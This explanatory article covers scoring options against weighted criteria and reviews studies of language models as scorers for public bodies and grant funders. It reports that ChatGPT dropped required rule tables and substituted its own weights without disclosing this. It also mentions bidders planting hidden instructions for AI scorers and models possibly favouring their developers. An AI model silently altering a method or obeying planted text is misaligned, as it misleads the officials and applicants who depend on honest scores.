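# Who should score the options in a governance decision: people, AI systems or both

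## How options are scored against weighted criteria

Public bodies often have to choose between options that are good in different ways, as when one bid for a contract costs less and another is more reliable. A common method for such choices is multi-criteria analysis. Officials list the options and the criteria for judging them, score each option on each criterion, weight each criterion by how much it counts, and add up the weighted scores. People have traditionally supplied these numbers, but AI systems now supply some of them. These systems include language models, which are trained on text and can read documents and answer in writing. Whether a public body should let AI systems do this depends partly on what the numbers mean and how much harm a wrong one can do.

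The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account of the method in 1976. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for British officials, remains one of the clearest explanations of the steps.

### The weighted sum

A support score is the number that says how well one option does on one criterion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A weight is the number that says how much a full swing from worst to best on a criterion counts in the total. Multiplying each of an option's support scores by the weight of its criterion, and adding the products, gives the option's total score:

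V = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the support scores on the n criteria and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The weights add up to 1, so V also falls between 0 and 100.

An imaginary town that floods can build a wall along the river, restore wetlands upstream to hold the water back, or buy the most exposed houses and relocate their owners. The council judges these options on four criteria. A high support score on cost means the option is cheap.

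| Criterion | Weight | Wall | Wetlands | Buy-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 0.4 | 85 | 60 | 90 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Environment | 0.2 | 35 | 90 | 70 |
| Public acceptance | 0.1 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| **Total score** | | **65** | **67** | **58** |

For the wetlands the sum is 24 + 18 + 18 + 7 = 67, which beats the wall by two points.

Small changes can reverse that result. When one of the wetlands' support scores falls, their total falls by the same number of points times the weight, so they keep their lead only if the fall is less than 2 divided by the weight. On risk reduction this margin is 2/0.4 = 5 points, so the wall would have won if the engineer had written 54 instead of 60. The margin is about 7 points on cost, 10 on environment and 20 on public acceptance. The result is even more sensitive to the weights. If the council moves just 0.025 of weight from environment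 to risk reduction, the two options tie at 66.25.

Buy-outs trail by nine points, and even a perfect 100 on risk reduction would add only four. Their cost score would have to rise from 20 to more than 50 for them to win. An error of the same size can therefore change the result in one cell of the table but not in another. Dodgson and colleagues stress that most such models are insensitive to many of their inputs, because scores on different criteria tend to move together and a change on one criterion tends to be outweighed by the others. They also note that when two options finish close together, choosing the second-best loses little. That is reassuring for a town that would be nearly as well off with a wall, but not for a firm that comes second in a tender and gets nothing.

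Adding up scores also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, which is not always true. If the town has no power to move families who refuse to go, a score of 20 on public acceptance should rule out buy-outs, whatever their other merits. The usual remedy is to set a minimum on such a criterion and drop the options that miss it before adding up the scores. A second assumption is that people can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, a practical sign of trouble is that someone asked for a preference answers that "it depends" on another criterion.

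### What a weight means

The council's weights of 0.4 and 0.2 mean that it would value a move from 0 to 100 on risk reduction twice as highly as the same move on environment. Setting or interpreting these weights requires knowing what 0 and 100 stand for on each scale. People often get this wrong because it is natural to weight a criterion by how important its name sounds. The official guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) uses the example of choosing a family car. If every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, however important it sounds, because it barely helps to distinguish between them.

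The flood example shows how this mistake can change the result. Its scores sit on fixed scales, whose ends the council chose before looking at any option. Suppose a consultant redraws each scale so that the worst of the three options gets 0 and the best gets 100, which is also standard practice. The options ran from 60 to 90 on risk reduction, so 100 points on the new scale cover only 30 on the old one, and the weight has to shrink accordingly. Adjusting all four criteria this way gives weights of 0.3 for risk reduction, 0.3 for cost, 0.275 for environment and 0.125 for public acceptance. The wetlands still win, by 70 to 65. If the consultant forgets to adjust the weights, the wall wins by 71 to 60, even though the facts and the council's views are the same.

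Swing weighting is the standard protection. In Dodgson and colleagues' version, a group first agrees which criterion has the swing that matters most and gives it 100. For each remaining criterion, members privately write down how its swing compares with the first, giving it 50 if it is worth half as much. They reveal their figures, those with extreme figures explain their reasoning, and the group discusses them before the decision maker or a few senior members settle the number. Dividing each final figure by the total gives weights that add up to 1.

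Even so, many people cannot say confidently that one swing is worth 1.3 times another, and find it easier to put criteria in order. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) surveys the formulas that turn such an order into weights. The simplest, rank sum, gives four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides by ten, which yields the flood weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A better-known formula, rank order centroid, averages all the sets of weights that fit the order. For four criteria it gives roughly 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, and with those weights the wall beats the wetlands by about four points. The winner here depends on the choice of formula, since the council's ranking of its criteria is the same in both cases.

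Setting weights is a different task from scoring. A hydrologist can tell the council how far a wetland lowers a flood, but has no special standing to say how much meadow is worth losing for lower water. Under the Government Analysis Function's approach, subject experts report how the options perform and keep their preferences out of it, while the "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences, including the weights. One person may hold both roles, but must keep them separate. Dodgson and colleagues say that whose preferences should count is ultimately a political question. A machine that produces support scores has therefore not taken over the whole decision, as long as someone with the authority to set the weights has done so separately. If a machine instead reads the bids and returns one overall mark, it has also set the weights, and nobody can see what they are.

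*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, accepts multi-criteria decision analysis with swing weights for cutting a long list of options to a short one. For the short list, it calls for an analysis of costs and benefits, in money where possible. It recommends against plain "weighting and scoring", on the grounds that this lacks an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent. The Government Analysis Function would take cost out of the flood table and compare it with the total score for the other criteria, so that the council could see what each extra point of benefit costs. The example keeps cost in the sum because that is the simplest way to show the arithmetic of a trade-off.

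### Criteria to look up, to forecast and to judge

Support scores differ in where they come from, and this affects who is fit to produce them.

For some criteria a scorer can look up the answer, such as the price in a bid, the distance to the nearest station, or whether a firm holds a licence. The scorer then converts that fact into a score. Dodgson and colleagues do this for regional jobs with a straight line from 200 jobs (score 0) to 1,000 jobs (score 100), so an option creating 600 jobs gets 50. The conversion can also follow a curve. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, a call centre that goes from 80 to 100 calls an hour gains 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 gains only about 10, because by then the extra capacity is worth little. Once someone has fixed the line or curve, a clerk or a program can read off the scores, and anyone can check them. Choosing the line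 or curve expresses a preference, so the people who set the weights should do it.

Other criteria need a forecast. In the flood example, risk reduction depends on future rainfall and on how a restored wetland will behave in twenty years. On the day of the decision, people can check the forecaster's method and record but not the score itself. The score also depends on how the scorer reports uncertainty. Where a forecast has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, Dodgson and colleagues suggest averaging the three. If an engineer thinks the wetlands will most likely score 60 on risk reduction but might score as little as 40 or as much as 65, the average is 55. Using this average instead of the engineer's best guess removes the wetlands' lead over the wall.

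The third kind of criterion needs a value judgement. Nobody can look up how much a wall spoils the riverfront or how worthwhile a research topic is, now or in twenty years. Scorers usually handle these criteria by direct rating, placing each option on a scale from 0 to 100. The Government Analysis Function regards this as the less rigorous method because a single number mixes how an option performs with how much the scorer likes that performance. Describing a few points on the scale in words, or giving sample cases with suggested scores, helps scorers use it consistently, but doesn't settle whose taste it should reflect.

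Most real criteria mix these kinds. Cost, for example, includes the purchase price of the houses, which is close to a fact, and the upkeep of a wall over fifty years, which is a forecast. A survey can measure public acceptance today, but acceptance once construction begins is a forecast. It often helps to split a criterion along these lines before deciding who should score it, because a scorer who is excellent at finding prices in a 200-page bid may have nothing useful to say about the riverfront.

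### Human, automated and hybrid scoring

In human scoring, people produce the support scores without seeing any from a machine. In automated scoring, an AI system produces them and the public body uses them unchanged. In hybrid scoring, people and an AI system both shape the support scores. A council that scores the options itself and uses a language model only to edit its minutes is still doing human scoring. If officials approve every machine score without checking it, the process is effectively automated, even if it is called hybrid.

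Hybrid scoring comes in three main forms. In the first, a person reviews the machine's score and may change it. A named person is then responsible for every score, but seeing the machine's score first creates risks of anchoring (letting a number already seen influence one's own estimate) and automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking).

In the second form, a person and a machine score the options separately and someone averages their scores. Averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't reduce errors that both scorers share, and an outlying score from either one still makes up half of the average. If the engineer gives the wetlands 60 on risk reduction and the machine gives 48, the average is 54, which is low enough for the wall to score higher overall.

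In the third form, the AI system scores everything and people check a sample. This makes little sense for three flood schemes, but it is useful for 300 grant applications scored on four criteria, which need 1,200 support scores. If people check 120 of those, they can estimate how often the system makes mistakes and perhaps correct a general tendency in its errors. Any particular bad score still has a nine in ten chance of going unchecked, which the affected applicant may not find acceptable.

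### What a good scorer must offer

The first requirement is accuracy about the differences between options, because these determine the ranking. Scoring every option ten points too high on a criterion raises all the weighted totals equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but an error that favours one option over another can change it. Score compression, the habit of giving all options similar scores on a criterion, shrinks these differences and so weakens that criterion's influence, whatever its official weight.

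A scorer can be right on average and still be inconsistent. Suppose the true totals are 65 for the wall and 67 for the wetlands, and each support score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is modest on a 100-point scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, the wall will score higher than the wetlands about three times in ten. Researchers measure consistency as reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same option agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. High reliability does not prove accuracy, because a scorer can make the same mistake every time.

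Resistance to manipulation matters because the people whose options are at stake have a strong incentive to influence the scorer. As Dodgson and colleagues warn, the people who know most about a subject may also have an interest in the outcome. This can bias their ratings without their noticing. Dodgson and colleagues would ideally have a scorer who is "both expert and disinterested", and where nobody fits that description they advise testing whether the result holds when the doubtful scores are changed. An AI system has no property at stake, but it can have biases of its own, and a bidder can tailor a document to it or even plant hidden instructions in the text. If the weights are public, a bidder also knows which criteria to focus on, since five extra points on a criterion weighted 0.4 are worth as much as twenty on one weighted 0.1.

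Finally, someone has to answer for the result, which means giving reasons to those who lost, correcting mistakes and bearing the consequences. Sound scores do not do this by themselves. Dodgson and colleagues recount how analysts in the United States ranked five possible sites for nuclear waste. The responsible federal department then picked the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and Congress opened an investigation, which supported the analysts' work but found the department's decision process flawed.

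## Tests of language models as scorers of policy options

Local governments that want to score climate policies soon find that they lack evidence. For example, few studies or specialists cover how a ban on leaf blowers would affect the quality of life in a town. The Penn Climate Decisions Lab in the United States tried using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to produce support scores instead. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, treat these scores as a first draft for officials and residents to revise, and ask whether they are credible enough for that use.

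### GPT-4 and thirteen climate policies

The thirteen options included green roofs, congestion charges and a ban on plastic bags. Nine of the eleven criteria concerned quality of life, including health, aesthetics and the strength of the community. The other two were mitigation (reducing emissions) and adaptation (coping with a changing climate). Filling in the table took 143 support scores, one for each option on each criterion.

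Each prompt described one policy and one criterion and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. Bina and colleagues print two of the answers, both about banning gasoline-powered leaf blowers. For adaptation, GPT-4 listed strengths and weaknesses and gave a 6, because cleaner air helps a town cope but the link is indirect. For mitigation, it defined 1 as negligible impact and 10 as transformative impact, then gave "4 to 5". The prompt had not defined the ends of the scale, so GPT-4 could have defined them differently when rating another policy, such as green roofs.

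To rank the policies, the researchers used TOPSIS, the Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. This method compares every option with two imaginary ones, an ideal that combines the best scores found on each criterion and an anti-ideal that combines the worst. The analyst rescales and weights the scores, then measures how far each option lies from the ideal (D⁺) and from the anti-ideal (D⁻), treating each criterion as one dimension of a space. The result is

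C = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

which is 1 for an option that is best on everything and 0 for one that is worst on everything. On the flood table, TOPSIS gives the wetlands 0.67, the wall 0.63 and the buy-outs 0.41, the same order as the weighted sum.

Bina and colleagues gave all eleven criteria equal weight, which favored quality of life over climate. Nine of the criteria were about quality of life and two were about climate, so quality of life had 82% of the weight. Electrifying the municipal vehicle fleet ranked second on the two climate criteria alone and seventh overall.

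For comparison, members of the lab scored 21 policies themselves from 0 to 5, using only the nine quality-of-life criteria. Most were students and a few were faculty members, and Bina and colleagues describe them as well informed but not expert. Two or more people scored each policy, discussed their scores and averaged them. The researchers then ranked the policies by nine methods and combined the rankings. Eleven policies appear in both exercises.

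| Policy | Rank from GPT-4's scores | Rank from lab members' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Complete streets | 1 | 2 |
| Safe streets | 2 | 1 |
| Personal transportation | 3 | 3 |
| Nature-based solutions | 4 | 4 |
| Energy efficiency in buildings | 5 | 8 |
| Resilience hubs | 6 | 7 |
| Electric municipal vehicles | 7 | 10 |
| Green roofs | 8 | 6 |
| Congestion charges | 9 | 11 |
| Food rescue | 10 | 5 |
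| Electric cooking in homes | 11 | 9 |

Bina and colleagues call this "rough agreement". Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.74 for the eleven policies but exactly 0 for the seven below the top four. If both sides use TOPSIS and only the nine shared criteria, the correlation for those seven falls to about −0.46, so the two orders tend to run in opposite directions. Seven policies are too few to prove much, but the two sides agree only in ranking the same four policies above the rest. A city with money for four policies would have got the same list from either side, but the fifth would have been energy efficiency according to GPT-4 and food rescue according to the lab.

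The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 or the lab members were right about food rescue, since the lab members had no special knowledge of it either. GPT-4 is also several generations behind current models, so its agreement and disagreement with the lab members are weak evidence of the scores a city would get from a model today.

### What counted as the right answer

Other researchers report how often a model was correct, which requires a set of correct answers for comparison. Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, had language models grade suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality, using labels such as "good", "fair", "average" and "poor". They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both old models, scored between 0.31 and 0.60 when given only the task, which the researchers summarise as around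 60% accuracy. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step raised the best results to between 0.72 and 0.78. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) three small open models on 500 examples. These scored between 0.92 and 0.99, or about 95% overall.

For the suppliers, the right answers came from a weighting formula, so a model that matches them 99% of the time has learned to approximate a calculation that a spreadsheet can do exactly. The formula's published weights are also odd, with 7.46% for late delivery and 4.45% for on-time delivery. If those figures work as points, a supplier scores higher by being late, and a model trained on the results learns to reward lateness. For the other two tasks, Wang and colleagues used labels that came with public datasets and treated them as expert evaluations, although the customer data are synthetic. The 95% result does show that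 a small model can learn an existing grading rule from a few hundred cases. That might be useful to a public body with an archive of past decisions, if it is willing to judge new cases the same way.

The choice of which answer counts as right also matters in a September 2026 test involving the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons. The decision maker rates how much more important one criterion is than another on a scale from 1 to 9. Someone who calls risk reduction twice as important as cost, and cost twice as important as environment, should call risk reduction four times as important as environment. A consistency ratio measures how far the answers depart from this logic, and by convention it should stay below 0.1.

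Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, tried the method on 60 legal questions, such as which category of trademark a word belongs to. Pairs of law students first worked through the questions by hand. The researchers discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent, so people find the method hard too. Four language models then answered the questions with and without the method. GPT-4o-mini rose from 73.3% correct to 78.3% when its prompt spelled out the steps, and to 81.7% when a coordinating program divided the work among specialised agents. The larger gain amounts to five questions. Two weaker models, Mistral and Llama 3, both fell from 68.3% to 43.3% when they took the steps one turn at a time.

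These percentages treat the answers in an existing legal benchmark as correct. When Han and colleagues treated the students' decisions as correct instead, the multi-agent version scored 69.3% and the single prompt 80.0%, so which design scores better depends on which answers are used. The paper is recent, but its models date from 2023 and 2024.

Some tests also use language models to judge the results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making*, built a system that extracts criteria from documents, weights them, scores each option from 1 to 9 and adds up the weighted scores. Since the resulting reports have no standard answers, language models judged which reports were better. To test whether the system could pick the better of two options, the researchers used seven pairs of good and bad prompts from an OpenAI guide, so a council could infer little from success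 on this test about how the system would score a flood wall.

### Setting weights and following the method

A language model that sets the weights takes on more of the decision than one that only fills in support scores. *Large language models as virtual experts?* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with ten regional experts who had weighted fourteen criteria for siting a solar power plant. With the best set-up, the models' weights correlated with the experts' consensus at 0.838, which approaches the usual level of agreement between experts. The best prompts told the model to act as a panel of experts.

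A correlation of 0.838 leaves about 30% of the variation in the experts' weights unexplained, and the remaining differences were systematic. The models gave too little weight to topography and too much to connections with existing infrastructure. These errors would favour the same kind of site every time, such as a steep hillside next to a power line, and averaging several models that share the tendency would not help. In the flood example, moving 0.025 of weight from one criterion to another produced a tie, so even a fairly small bias could settle a close decision. Memduhoğlu and colleagues present their framework as a testbed and don't propose to replace experts in high-stakes energy decisions.

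Language models can also lose track of the method. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 to help choose an electric car for up to €35,000 in Slovenia. They used DEX, a method that replaces numbers with words such as "low" and "high" and combines them through tables of rules. Within about a minute, both chatbots produced a detailed and well-organised list of criteria, which the researchers consider a language model's most valuable contribution to the process. The chatbots also did well at collecting facts about the cars, although some of the facts were out of date.

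The problems arose when ChatGPT evaluated the cars. It dropped most of the rule tables without disclosing this, turned the words into numbers from 1 to 4 and took an average using weights of its own. In another session it wrote out a weighted sum correctly but gave the result as 3.15 instead of 3.2. Bohanec and colleagues relied on their own impressions as decision analysts and did not count errors over many runs, so their work does not provide an error rate. They recommend using the model to suggest criteria and gather data, and ordinary software to do the calculations, which takes little effort whatever the error rate.

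### Evidence from models of 2026

None of these tests used a model released in 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test in which a 2026 model scores public policies against weighted criteria. The closest recent work is *EuroExec* (2026), which put 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe to six frontier models. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours on the evaluation. A response counted as solving a question if it covered 60% of a checklist and scored 3 out of 5 for quality, a standard the paper calls generous. The best models solved barely half of the questions, while human experts solved more than 90%.

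Writing a good answer to a business question is harder than rating an option on one criterion, so the gap may overstate how badly the same models would score flood schemes. But *EuroExec* also reports that language models used to grade answers missed critical information and failed to reproduce the variety of human evaluations. That finding is directly relevant to scoring, and it concerns the kind of open-ended decisions that public bodies face.

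### Errors that have nothing to do with the options

Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model that grades text. Many of a judge's errors come from how people ask for the score or from superficial features of the text.

Prompt wording and scale design can both shift the scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares twelve combinations of prompt and scale for rating the sentiment and toxicity of texts. It counts how many judges have an average bias above 0.2 points or an average error above 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. On the 0–100 scale of the flood table, these limits are about 3 and 8 points. The wetlands lose to the wall if their score on risk reduction falls by more than 5 points, so a judge could stay within the limit for average error and still pick the wrong scheme.

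*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the scores Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models give summaries also depend heavily on the scoring range set in the prompt. Models from the same family have similar biases, so one model's bias can be used to cancel another's. This correction improved the rank correlation with human judgments by up to 11.7% in relative terms, which would raise a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.56. Averaging two models from one family would leave most of the shared bias in place.

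A judge that sees several options at once may favour one because of its position in the list. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical ratings, adds in its review of earlier work that the order of the items in a scoring guide can also change the scores. Bina and colleagues avoided the effect of list position by asking about one policy at a time, but this left GPT-4 without a fixed standard of comparison. Asking about all the options together, several times and in shuffled orders, would address both the effect of list position and the lack of a standard.

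Earlier scores can also influence later ones. People are known to anchor in this way, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that anchoring compromises the independence of language models too when a previous score remains in the text they process. This can easily happen, for example when a bidder revises a proposal and the system's record of the first version includes its score. Starting a fresh session for each score removes the anchor.

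Judges also tend to prefer longer text, whatever its quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) notes that earlier research identified length as a dominant confound, a factor that affects scores alongside quality and is easily mistaken for it. A bidder can exploit this by padding a document, though a page limit restricts how much they can add. Language models tend to give higher scores to their own output, which puts an applicant who writes without one at a disadvantage.

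Leniency is less dangerous, because adding the same number of points to every option does not change their ranking. It does harm when an option must reach a minimum score to qualify, or when a model has scored some of the options and people have scored the others. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five language models judged assessments of how risky it is to process payments for particular merchants. Their scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the consensus of 26 experts from the payments industry.

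Much of the evidence on such errors comes from tasks like grading summaries and chatbot answers, and the errors may be larger or smaller with planning documents. A public body can measure them on its own material before it relies on a model. For example, it can have the model score the same twenty bids again with the order reversed, the prompt reworded or a few pages of padding added, and count how often the winner changes.

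### How score compression changes the winner

*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), a paper on combining language models with multi-criteria analysis, notes that the models' scores often cluster, frequently near the middle of the scale. This makes options harder to tell apart, because random errors are larger relative to the differences between scores. The problem is easy to overlook because each score looks reasonable on its own.

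The environment scores in the flood example average 65. Suppose a language model ranks the three schemes correctly on environment but puts each score half as far from 65 as it should be, and gets every other score right.

| | Wall | Wetlands | Buy-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment score, original | 35 | 90 | 70 |
| Environment score, compressed | 50 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| Total score, original | 65 | 67 | 58 |
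| Total score, compressed | **68** | **64.5** | **57.5** |

The wall now wins by 3.5 points, although the council has not changed the weights. Environment still has a weight of 0.2, but halving the spread of its scores has the same effect on the gaps between the schemes as cutting that weight to 0.1. A smaller reduction would also change the result, since the wetlands lose their lead once the spread shrinks by about 18%.

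The usual checks would not detect this compression. The compressed environment scores have a correlation of 1 with the original scores, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between them. A researcher who compared the model with experts on this criterion by correlation would report complete agreement.

If a model compressed the scores equally on every criterion, the compression alone would not change the order of the totals, but random errors would change it more often. With the random errors assumed earlier for the flood table, the wrong scheme would come out ahead about four times in ten instead of three. Uneven compression is the greater risk, and it seems likely where a table mixes facts with judgments. A model may spread out its scores for cost, where the documents contain figures, and bunch them for environment, where it has little evidence. Cost would then count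 for more in the totals than the council had agreed.

Rescaling each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100 removes this kind of compression. In the example, the environment scores become 0, 100 and 64 whether or not the model has compressed them. But the council has to base the adjusted weights on the real difference between a spoiled riverfront and a restored wetland, because weights calculated from the compressed scores would reintroduce the error.

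### When the model's developer has a stake

An AI company may bid for a contract, want permission for a data centre or have strong views on a proposed law about AI while its own model is helping to score the options. A human scorer with such an interest would have to declare it and step aside. When a language model does the scoring, the interest belongs to the company that trained it, which also decides what the model learns, which instructions it receives and when it changes.

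No published study appears to test whether models favour their developers' interests when they score options for a public body. Research on self-preference comes closest, and its results are mixed. Several papers have found that models inflate the scores of their own output. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, however, found that some models rated their own work more harshly than the other models did, and that their scores were the closest to those of the human experts. Both findings concern models scoring their own text. A model that does this fairly could still give a bid a higher score because it came from the model's developer.

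Accidental bias is more plausible than deliberate bias, which would be risky for a company because it could lose far more than one contract if the bias were discovered. A developer's training material may contain more favourable descriptions of its own products than of its rivals', or the company may have tuned the model to talk about AI regulation in a certain way. Officials using the model could not easily see this, and the developer might not know about it.

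Researchers could test whether a language model favors its developer when it scores options. One test is to swap the companies' names in otherwise identical bids and compare the scores. Another is to have models from several developers score the same options and see whether each ranks its own developer higher than the other models do. The second test fails when all the developers want the same outcome, as they may when the options are strict and lenient rules for AI companies, because their models could then agree and still be biased. Until someone has run such tests, it is sensible to treat a model like any other scorer with an interest and keep it out of decisions in which its developer stands to gain or lose.

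### Agreement with experts and correct scores

Most of these studies measure how well a model agrees with people and draw conclusions about how well it scores. Experts are themselves an imperfect standard, and those who assess research grants often disagree with one another. The gap between agreement and accuracy can be large. If a panel's scores have a correlation of a with the true scores, and a model's scores have a correlation of r with the panel's, the model's correlation with the truth must lie between

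ar − √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)) and ar + √((1 − a²)(1 − r²))

Suppose a is 0.7 and r is 0.84, about the figure from the solar study. The model's correlation with the truth could then be anything from 0.20 to 0.98, and its agreement with the panel doesn't show where in that range it falls. It is near the bottom if the model copies the panel's mistakes and adds its own, and near the top if the model differs from the panel mainly where the panel is wrong.

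An overall figure can also hide low agreement on particular criteria. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model and eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics rated responses on three criteria. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the people's was 0.71 overall, but it was 0.79 for how caring a response was, 0.54 for how useful it was and 0.53 for how human it sounded. Someone choosing a tutor would presumably care most about usefulness, where agreement was much weaker than it was overall. A public body needs the correlation for each criterion, especially those with the largest weights.

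A model sometimes agrees with a standard because the standard was in its training data. Han and colleagues also asked models to rank ten leading universities and compared the results with two well-known published rankings. Those rankings have been widely available online for years, so the models may have partly reproduced them. They could not do this for a new flood scheme, which has no published answer.

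Better evidence would differ by criterion. For facts, officials can check the model's scores against the documents rather than against expert opinion. For value judgments, a model can at best match the people who have the authority to make them, and agreement with ten engineers or a group of students doesn't show that it does. For forecasts, a council can record the risk-reduction scores its engineer and the model give today and compare both with the water levels after the next few floods.

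## Expert panels and AI assessment of research grants at UKRI

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public funder of research, announced in September 2026 that it would change how it assesses grant applications. Two of the eight measures it listed are trials that directly concern scoring. One will use weighted multi-criteria assessment to balance each application's excellence against the funding call's strategic aims. The other will run AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made.

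UKRI did not announce any criteria or weights for the weighting trial. It named the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that experiments with ways of funding research, as its partner for the AI trial, but did not specify a model, sample or measure of success. Neither trial seems to have produced results yet.

UKRI wants to at least halve its processing times by 2031. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target, according to Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved. Together those changes cut an average applicant's chance of success by more than 70%. Generative AI probably accounts for some of the growth in applications, because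 it makes them easier to write. Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports increases of 14% to 142% at other funders, beginning soon after ChatGPT launched.

UKRI promises to keep human judgement at the centre of funding decisions. The better that judgement is, the more the promise protects applicants and the more useful past decisions are for testing AI.

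### How far reviewers agree

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained the scores for 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. Outside experts had scored each application from 1 to 6. Before the funding panel met, its members read those reviews and gave the shortlisted applications their own scores from 0 to 10. The average rank correlation between the scores of two people assessing the same applications was 0.24 for outside experts and 0.38 for panel members.

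Panel members may agree more because they use the scale more consistently, as Thelwall and colleagues suggest. But they had also read the same outside reviews, so a mistake in one review could shift all their scores in the same direction. On the other hand, they scored only the stronger applications, and it is harder to agree on an order when the options are close together.

Other studies have found similar or lower agreement. John Jerrim and Robert De Vries (2023) studied about 4,000 social science proposals and found a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers' scores, a figure that Thelwall and colleagues cite. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's own procedures. They found no agreement, as two scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different ones. NIH had eventually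 funded all 25, some after revision, so the study compared only good applications and is weak evidence about reviewers' ability to spot bad ones.

Reviewers can still disagree after discussing their scores. In September 2026 the complaints committee of the Croatian Science Foundation found that reviewers' average scores sometimes remained six or more points apart after the foundation had asked them to reconcile their scores, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. Many had kept their original scores.

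Rankings can also change from one stage to the next. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research, ranks applications by remote review and then interviews the best. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that applications in the 2020 round moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the two stages. If the two rankings had been unrelated, the expected average would have been 3.97 places, so the remote ranking barely predicted the final one. The researchers take this movement as a sign of how much the interviews matter. The interviews may have revealed a great deal about the applicants, but they may instead have made the results more random.

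Some disagreement is useful. A statistician and a chemist may score the same application differently because each sees a real strength or weakness that the other misses. Averaging then combines what they know. If the correlation between single reviewers is r, the reliability of an average of k reviewers is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.24, the combined score of three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.49. Reaching 0.8 would take thirteen reviewers per application, which a funder short of reviewers could not manage.

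### Scoring criteria and combining them

The case for weighted assessment rests partly on findings in psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared predictions made by clinicians with predictions made by simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people are good at choosing which factors matter and at judging each one, but poor at combining them. A reviewer may treat a weak budget as decisive in one application and overlook it in the next, whereas a formula gives it the same weight every time.

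In one of Dawes's examples, a graduate admissions committee's overall ratings correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the students. Adding up test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous college, with equal rather than carefully chosen weights, gave a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because only students it had admitted received later ratings, which narrowed the range of its own scores.

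This suggests asking UKRI's reviewers for a support score on each criterion and calculating the total from those scores. That works only if reviewers judge the criteria separately. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, asked its assessors to score ten criteria. Salter and Salandra (2026), in *Rebuilding the Assessment System*, describe an audit of 34,869 evaluations, which found that the ten criteria functioned as a single judgement. An assessor who liked a project apparently scored it well on everything. The agency's decision to weight the ten equally still affected which projects won money, presumably because small differences in score matter near the cut-off.

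Salter and Salandra, who advised Innovate UK on its reform, found little indication of favouritism by location or gender. The agency has since developed a framework with five areas: why, what, how, commercial intent, and finance and value for money. Assessors may find fewer criteria easier to tell apart, but another audit would be needed to check this.

UKRI could run into the same problem. If it gives strategic fit a weight of 0.3 and reviewers score fit according to how much they admire the science, the weight will have little effect. Having scientists score excellence and programme officials score strategic fit would help, and would also keep scientists from deciding how well a project serves the government's aims.

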